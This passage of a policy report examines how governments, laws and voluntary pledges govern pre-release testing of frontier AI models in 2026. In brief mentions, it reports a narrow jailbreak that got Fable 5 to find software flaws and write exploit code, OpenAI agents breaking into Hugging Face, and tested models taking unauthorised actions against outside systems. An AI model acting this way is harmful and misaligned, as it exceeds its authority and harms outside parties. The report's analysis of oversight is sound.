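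Taxpayers fund these testers, so they don't lose a client when they publish a critical report. They still depend on companies in other ways. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government testers technical staff to work alongside them and a significant amount of computing power. Governments also have their own interests. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, one purpose of the American testing agreements is to keep officials informed about international AI competition. Officials who want American companies to win might hesitate to publish bad news about them.

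### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models from the leading American developers before release:

| | AI Security Institute | CAISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place in government | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, since July 2026 | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce |
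| How it gets models | Agreements with developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI | Agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Main subjects | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, safeguards | Abilities and risks that matter for national security |
| Openness | Publishes some results, and free testing software called Inspect | Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public reporting |

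The institutes get models through agreements, so they can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. A change of government can also change what they do. MeriTalk reports that CAISI announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

CAISI added the other three companies on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

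In testing one model, the British institute found several serious vulnerabilities that could have helped people develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, because many government tests are confidential. Problems are fixed only if the developer agrees that they need fixing.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities. Much of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) is about defending government computers. Section 3, which covers new AI models, gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up two things.

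One was a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests that measure how well models can hack. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
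- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order sets no date for the public release. If a company hands over a model on 1 March and the government uses the full period, partners can start using it on 31 March and the public some time after that. Thirty days would be enough for the 20 business days that AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, calls "often necessary". But 30 days is a maximum, so the government could get much less time, such as three days.

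The tests cover only hacking. A model that could help someone design a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The order also doesn't specify what should happen if a model does alarmingly well. Section 3 ends by ruling out its use to create mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Going by the text, a developer could therefore refuse to take part, or take part and ignore the results.

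The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how this could leave gaps. Major developers might decline to participate, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new funding. Gathering sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target for hackers.

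### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration forced two models off the market without using it.

Before Fable 5 launched on 9 June, American and British government testers, private groups and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks.

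Researchers at Amazon found a narrower one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive, a type of order that normally restricts sending sensitive technology abroad. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

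Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

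If that is right, the technique gave attackers almost nothing new, and it was a poor reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people. But the most detailed public account of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose. An official could also reasonably have worried that a bypass found so soon suggested worse ones would follow.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. According to a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, quoted by 9to5Mac, Anthropic no longer needed an export licence because it had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity.

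Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it blocks more harmless coding requests too. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the department seems to have forced the withdrawal of a product that its own specialists considered well protected. They may have reached this view only after the directive, in which case the department acted before they had finished checking.

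The episode shows that the US government can block access to a model even without a licensing law. Just Security had argued that the administration could lawfully create a licensing scheme only under an existing law or a new one passed by Congress. For Fable 5, the Commerce Department used existing export control powers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known case of its kind.

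Export controls are poorly suited to this job because they restrict who can use a model but don't require it to be safe. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American. A company that had verified every user's nationality might have been able to keep serving Americans, even if its safeguards had the same weakness.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It thought the process in this case met none of those standards.

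### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to release it only to a small group at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

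The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government who was taking part. OpenAI also argued that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

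CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that everyone would get the model two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

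The official was right about the order. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a rival's best models off the market, so refusing the request would have been risky. OpenAI probably had other reasons to cooperate too, because Axios' source said it was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's withdrawal.

The delay did nothing about a more serious danger inside OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face two days after the public launch.

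### A framework that nobody can read

The White House completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official who announced the framework didn't immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The administration then discussed the tests with companies but didn't publish the framework.

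The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether developers may share models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

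TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) cites an Axios report that the review applies only to closed models, whose developers keep tight control of them. That would exclude models whose weights anyone can download, which would be a strange gap. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but no company can recall copies that people have already downloaded, so testing before release matters more for an open model with the same abilities.

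Under the order, developers and officials would choose the trusted partners together, but the government also seems to have more say over early access than that. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that companies need government approval, through a programme called Gold Eagle, before Anthropic or OpenAI can give them early access. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources dispute this.

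These choices matter because a bank that gets a strong hacking model a month before the public does can use it to find and fix its own weaknesses, while one left off the list has to start looking on the same day as the attackers.

### Britain's place in the queue

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which relied on Politico's reporting. A senior US official explained that these were American companies and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

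On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute usually tests models before their release, but Kelly reported that it would not get access to these three. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly's article came out, and it is unclear how long the restriction lasted.

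If the policy did apply to every model, it didn't always shut the British out, because they had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. When the British test second, the developer has to wait longer. If each institute needs ten business days, the developer waits two weeks when they test at the same time, but four when one waits for the other. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to launch after the American tests, and the British testers can then only find problems in a model that people are already using.

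Losing the British test also means some dangers are tested less thoroughly. The American framework covers hacking, while the British institute has also tested whether models would sabotage safety research. Even on hacking, a second team using its own methods can find problems the first team missed.

The United States may have good reasons to be careful about who receives an unreleased model with its safeguards turned off. In July, models that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions against outside systems. But the official cited the companies' nationality, a reason that would apply equally to a foreign tester with perfect security.

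The episode exposed a weakness in Britain's reliance on agreements with companies. Even with excellent staff and a good relationship with a developer, the institute can lose access because another government asks the developer to wait.

### The argument over secrecy

The government has good reason to keep the hacking tests themselves secret. If it published them, developers could train their models on the answers, as can happen with any public benchmark. The tests might also reveal which weaknesses in important systems the government knows about. If the government published an exact threshold, a developer might be tempted to aim just below it.

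The case for flexibility is also reasonable, because models have outgrown many tests within months and Congress can't rewrite a law that often. NIST describes the CAISI agreements as flexible enough to respond quickly as AI advances. Officials could also adapt to a particular model, as they did when they let a few companies use GPT-5.6 while tests continued.

But neither argument is a reason to keep the rules of the process secret. The government could publish which kinds of model it reviews, how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it, without revealing any test questions. Unless it publishes these rules, a company can't predict how officials will treat its next model, and the public can't tell whether officials treat rival companies equally.

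Another criticism, from the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no outside technical expert in a position to catch a mistake.

The order doesn't make clear what the NSA director decides. It directs several agencies to develop the tests and determine the threshold, and then adds that "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", after consulting other officials. This could mean the threshold, the decision about each model, or both. In any case, the director has great influence over a decision that outsiders can't check. The government could fail to review a dangerous model if the threshold is too high, or delay useful models for no good reason if it is too low.

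The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models as third parties. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and restrictions on outside work keep them from depending on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

This would be a clear improvement, though the centres wouldn't be fully independent. Many of them work for the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they might be reluctant to contradict it. They would be better at catching honest technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

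*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, another proposal from 2026, would spread the work across more government bodies. Within six months, NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together publish hazard levels for AI, similar to the biosafety levels used in laboratories, with required safeguards for each level. Developers would know in advance what the government expects, even if the tests stayed secret.

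The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, worries mainly about political pressure in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the June withdrawal works as a threat to every other developer, so "voluntary" requests are no longer voluntary. It also points out that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts. In a secret system, it says, officials could hold back one company's model and let through a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested. The think tank doesn't claim that this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

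The criticism isn't only partisan. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime and cites the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. "Licensing" may be too strong a word for two cases, particularly as OpenAI got its general release within two weeks. But the companies had neither published criteria nor a decision they could appeal, which are the main benefits of a licensing system.

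The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, provided that the government discloses the restriction and the company can challenge it in court. Congress might also be able to overrule the restriction. Under such a law, the Commerce Department could still have acted within hours on 12 June, but it would soon have had to defend its evidence before a judge.

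## What do laws and public pledges require before release?

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require testing, disclosure or both from frontier developers. None of these laws makes a developer wait for official approval before a release, as drug companies must, and they leave large gaps in outside checking. Six American companies have also signed a pledge with the White House to bring in outside auditors or evaluators.

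### From the EU AI Act to the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has special duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the company that provides such a model must:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks
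- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware from attackers

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, including to American companies that offer their models in Europe. Article 55 doesn't require outside testers. An introductory passage in the Act mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", which leaves the choice largely to the company.

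The requirement to use outsiders comes from a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the regulator how it does so. The Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

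The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. With two exceptions, qualified independent evaluators must also test the model for these risks, in addition to the company's own tests.

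A company can skip the outside tests for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the full process. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the company must know of no other difference that would raise the risk. This is sensible for small updates, but it relies on benchmarks that can distinguish between strong models. If both models score 97% on a saturated test, the new one could be much more capable and still qualify.

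The other exception is for a company that looks early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but can't find one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few evaluators are available, a company could plausibly end up in this position even if it acts in good faith.

The Code calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means in practice, as Charnock and colleagues, who proposed the three access levels, point out. For testing after release, Samwald and colleagues list the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. That is close to AL1, the lowest level. An evaluator who wanted to fine-tune a model before release would have to argue that appropriate access includes fine-tuning.

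### What the EU's AI Office can enforce

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must send a Model Report describing the risks and protections to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the report must arrive before the company places the model on the market. The Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the company acts in good faith and provides an interim report. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, so a company can send it and launch the same day.

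According to BCLP, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require a company to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than those of the American states, though the Commission will mostly use them after a model's launch.

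These requirements are also tied to the European market. The research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release, so the duty to report on a model before selling it would probably not have applied.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The main duties apply to developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

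A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds, secures its model weights, uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and reviews its protections before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. By the time it releases a new frontier model, the company must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and says how much outside evaluators were involved.

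A company could comply by writing that no outside evaluator took part. But if its framework promises an outside test, skipping the test breaks the law. SB 53 therefore turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. The company writes those promises and can change them, but it must publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

SB 53 also covers models that the public never sees. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. That is an advantage over a release report, but quarterly summaries would have been too slow to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

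New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fine to $1 million, and brought the bill close to California's law.

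The amended act follows SB 53 on frameworks, release reports and internal use. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Neither state requires an audit. Illinois does, under the law it enacted in July 2026:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Audits from 2028 |
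| Annual revenue of the developers covered | Over $500 million for the main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million for audits |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million for a first violation |

California has twice considered requiring audits. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required them every year from 2026. An early draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement before passing the bill.

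California's computing threshold creates another gap. A developer that learns to train more efficiently could build a stronger model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and the model would fall outside the state's definition however dangerous it was. The EU's lower threshold would still cover it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page accord on frontier models. The administration now calls AI "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the European Code, are not on the list.

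The companies promised four layers of control. They will monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team and an outside reviewer will each check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a promise that each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls and monitoring work as intended.

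Under that wording, an auditor could confirm that a filter works as the company intended without considering whether the intended protection is sufficient. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a company's controls and then assess them. The accord also doesn't connect the assessment to any release.

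In December, the White House published deadlines. According to Stan, besides hiring an auditor, each company should set up an internal safety team and announce a timetable for its technical controls by the end of 2026. It should then set minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January 2027. The deadlines make it easier to see which companies are late, but each company still writes its own standards.

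The accord has no means of enforcement. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, a company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment and perhaps trouble with an administration that had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

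### One release under all four

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has $3 billion in annual revenue and has signed both the European Code and the accord. It has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. Its staff start using the model in December 2026, and the developer plans to launch it in the United States and Europe on 15 February 2027.

| | What it must test | What it must disclose | What outsiders must check | When it can release without an outside check |
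| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code | The four named risks and any others it identifies, with state-of-the-art methods | A Model Report to the AI Office | The model, for each systemic risk | The model is "similarly safe", or the company can't find a qualified evaluator |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever its framework promises | Its framework and a release report to the public; summaries on internal use to the state | Nothing, unless the framework promises it | Whenever its framework allows |
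| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California, with New York's own office overseeing it | Nothing, unless the framework promises it | Whenever its framework allows |
| White House Accord | Its models' abilities and alignment, during training and use | Nothing specific before a release | Whether its controls work as intended | At any time, because the accord is voluntary |

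The European rules have the most effect if the model is a large step beyond the company's last one. The company would then have to find evaluators for four very different risks, probably by December, so that they have reasonable time to test. Americans would normally benefit from the same tests, since the company is launching the same model in Europe and the United States.

The company could still avoid an outside check if its new model scored about the same as the old one. In Europe, it would claim the "similarly safe" exception and explain the claim to the AI Office. In California and New York, it would report that no outside evaluator took part. To honour the accord, it would have hired an auditor in December, but the auditor might not have started work by February. This would be lawful if the model was in fact similarly safe and the company had promised nothing more in its framework.

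Launching only in the United States would be even simpler, because the company wouldn't need the exception. The government tests under Executive Order 14409 wouldn't close the gap either, since they are voluntary and cover only hacking. Illinois's audits won't start until 2028, and because they are yearly, a company could release a model between audits.

### Mandatory audits or disclosure alone

Supporters of disclosure can point out that it works now, because a company can publish its test methods without waiting for anyone to train auditors or agree on standards. If a company has to state publicly that no outsider tested its model, customers and journalists can ask why. Disclosure rules also suit a field where tests go out of date within months, because the company can change its methods without a new law.

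An audit requirement could do harm if it came too early. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and if developers chose and paid their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did, the result might be many favourable but untrustworthy reports. Desai also worries that smaller developers won't be able to afford assurance, but that objection is weak for laws with a $500 million revenue threshold. The top estimate for a basic audit is $600,000, about 0.1% of that revenue.

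Trump also justified self-policing by saying that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. METR's work at Anthropic suggests otherwise, since its reviewers found a flawed survey and a misleading public statement without needing to understand the model completely.

The main weakness of disclosure is that the company supplies the information. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the state can punish one only if somebody discovers it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff raised months before the Hugging Face breach. A release report written by the company's leaders might never have mentioned those concerns. An auditor who read internal messages and interviewed staff would have been more likely to find them.

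Detecting violations helps only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the San Francisco developer could earn an extra $5 million by skipping an outside test that its framework promised. California would fine it at most $1 million, so skipping the test would be profitable even if the company was certain to be caught. In Europe, the maximum fine would be $90 million, so skipping a required test would be unprofitable if the chance of receiving that fine was above about 6%. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation would add to the company's losses in both places, but audits would deter more violations in California if the state also raised its fines.

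Some critics would rely more on lawsuits. Alex Pascal, head of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, Duball reports. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. The threat of damages gives companies a reason to be careful even about problems that no rule covers. But courts act after the harm, and no payment could make up for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people.

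The case for mandatory audits is strongest for facts that an auditor can check today. These include whether the company ran the tests it reported, whether a safety review took place before staff used the model, and whether the filters cover every way of accessing the model. A law could require audits of these facts first and add judgements about how dangerous a model is once evaluators agree on better standards. Illinois has until 2028 to decide which kind of audit to require.
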